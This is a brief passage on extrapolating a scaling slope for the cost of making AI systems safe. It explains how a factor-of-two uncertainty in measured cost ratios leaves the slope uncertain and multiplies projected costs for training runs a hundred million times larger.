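A shallow slope would be encouraging, but it would come from small networks and a property much simpler than general safety. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in s. If each cost ratio is uncertain by a factor of two, measurements across a millionfold range of training costs determine s only to within about 0.1. For a training run a hundred million times larger than the largest in the experiment, a slope of 1.1 instead of 1 would multiply the cost ratio by about 6, and a slope of 1.3 by about 250.
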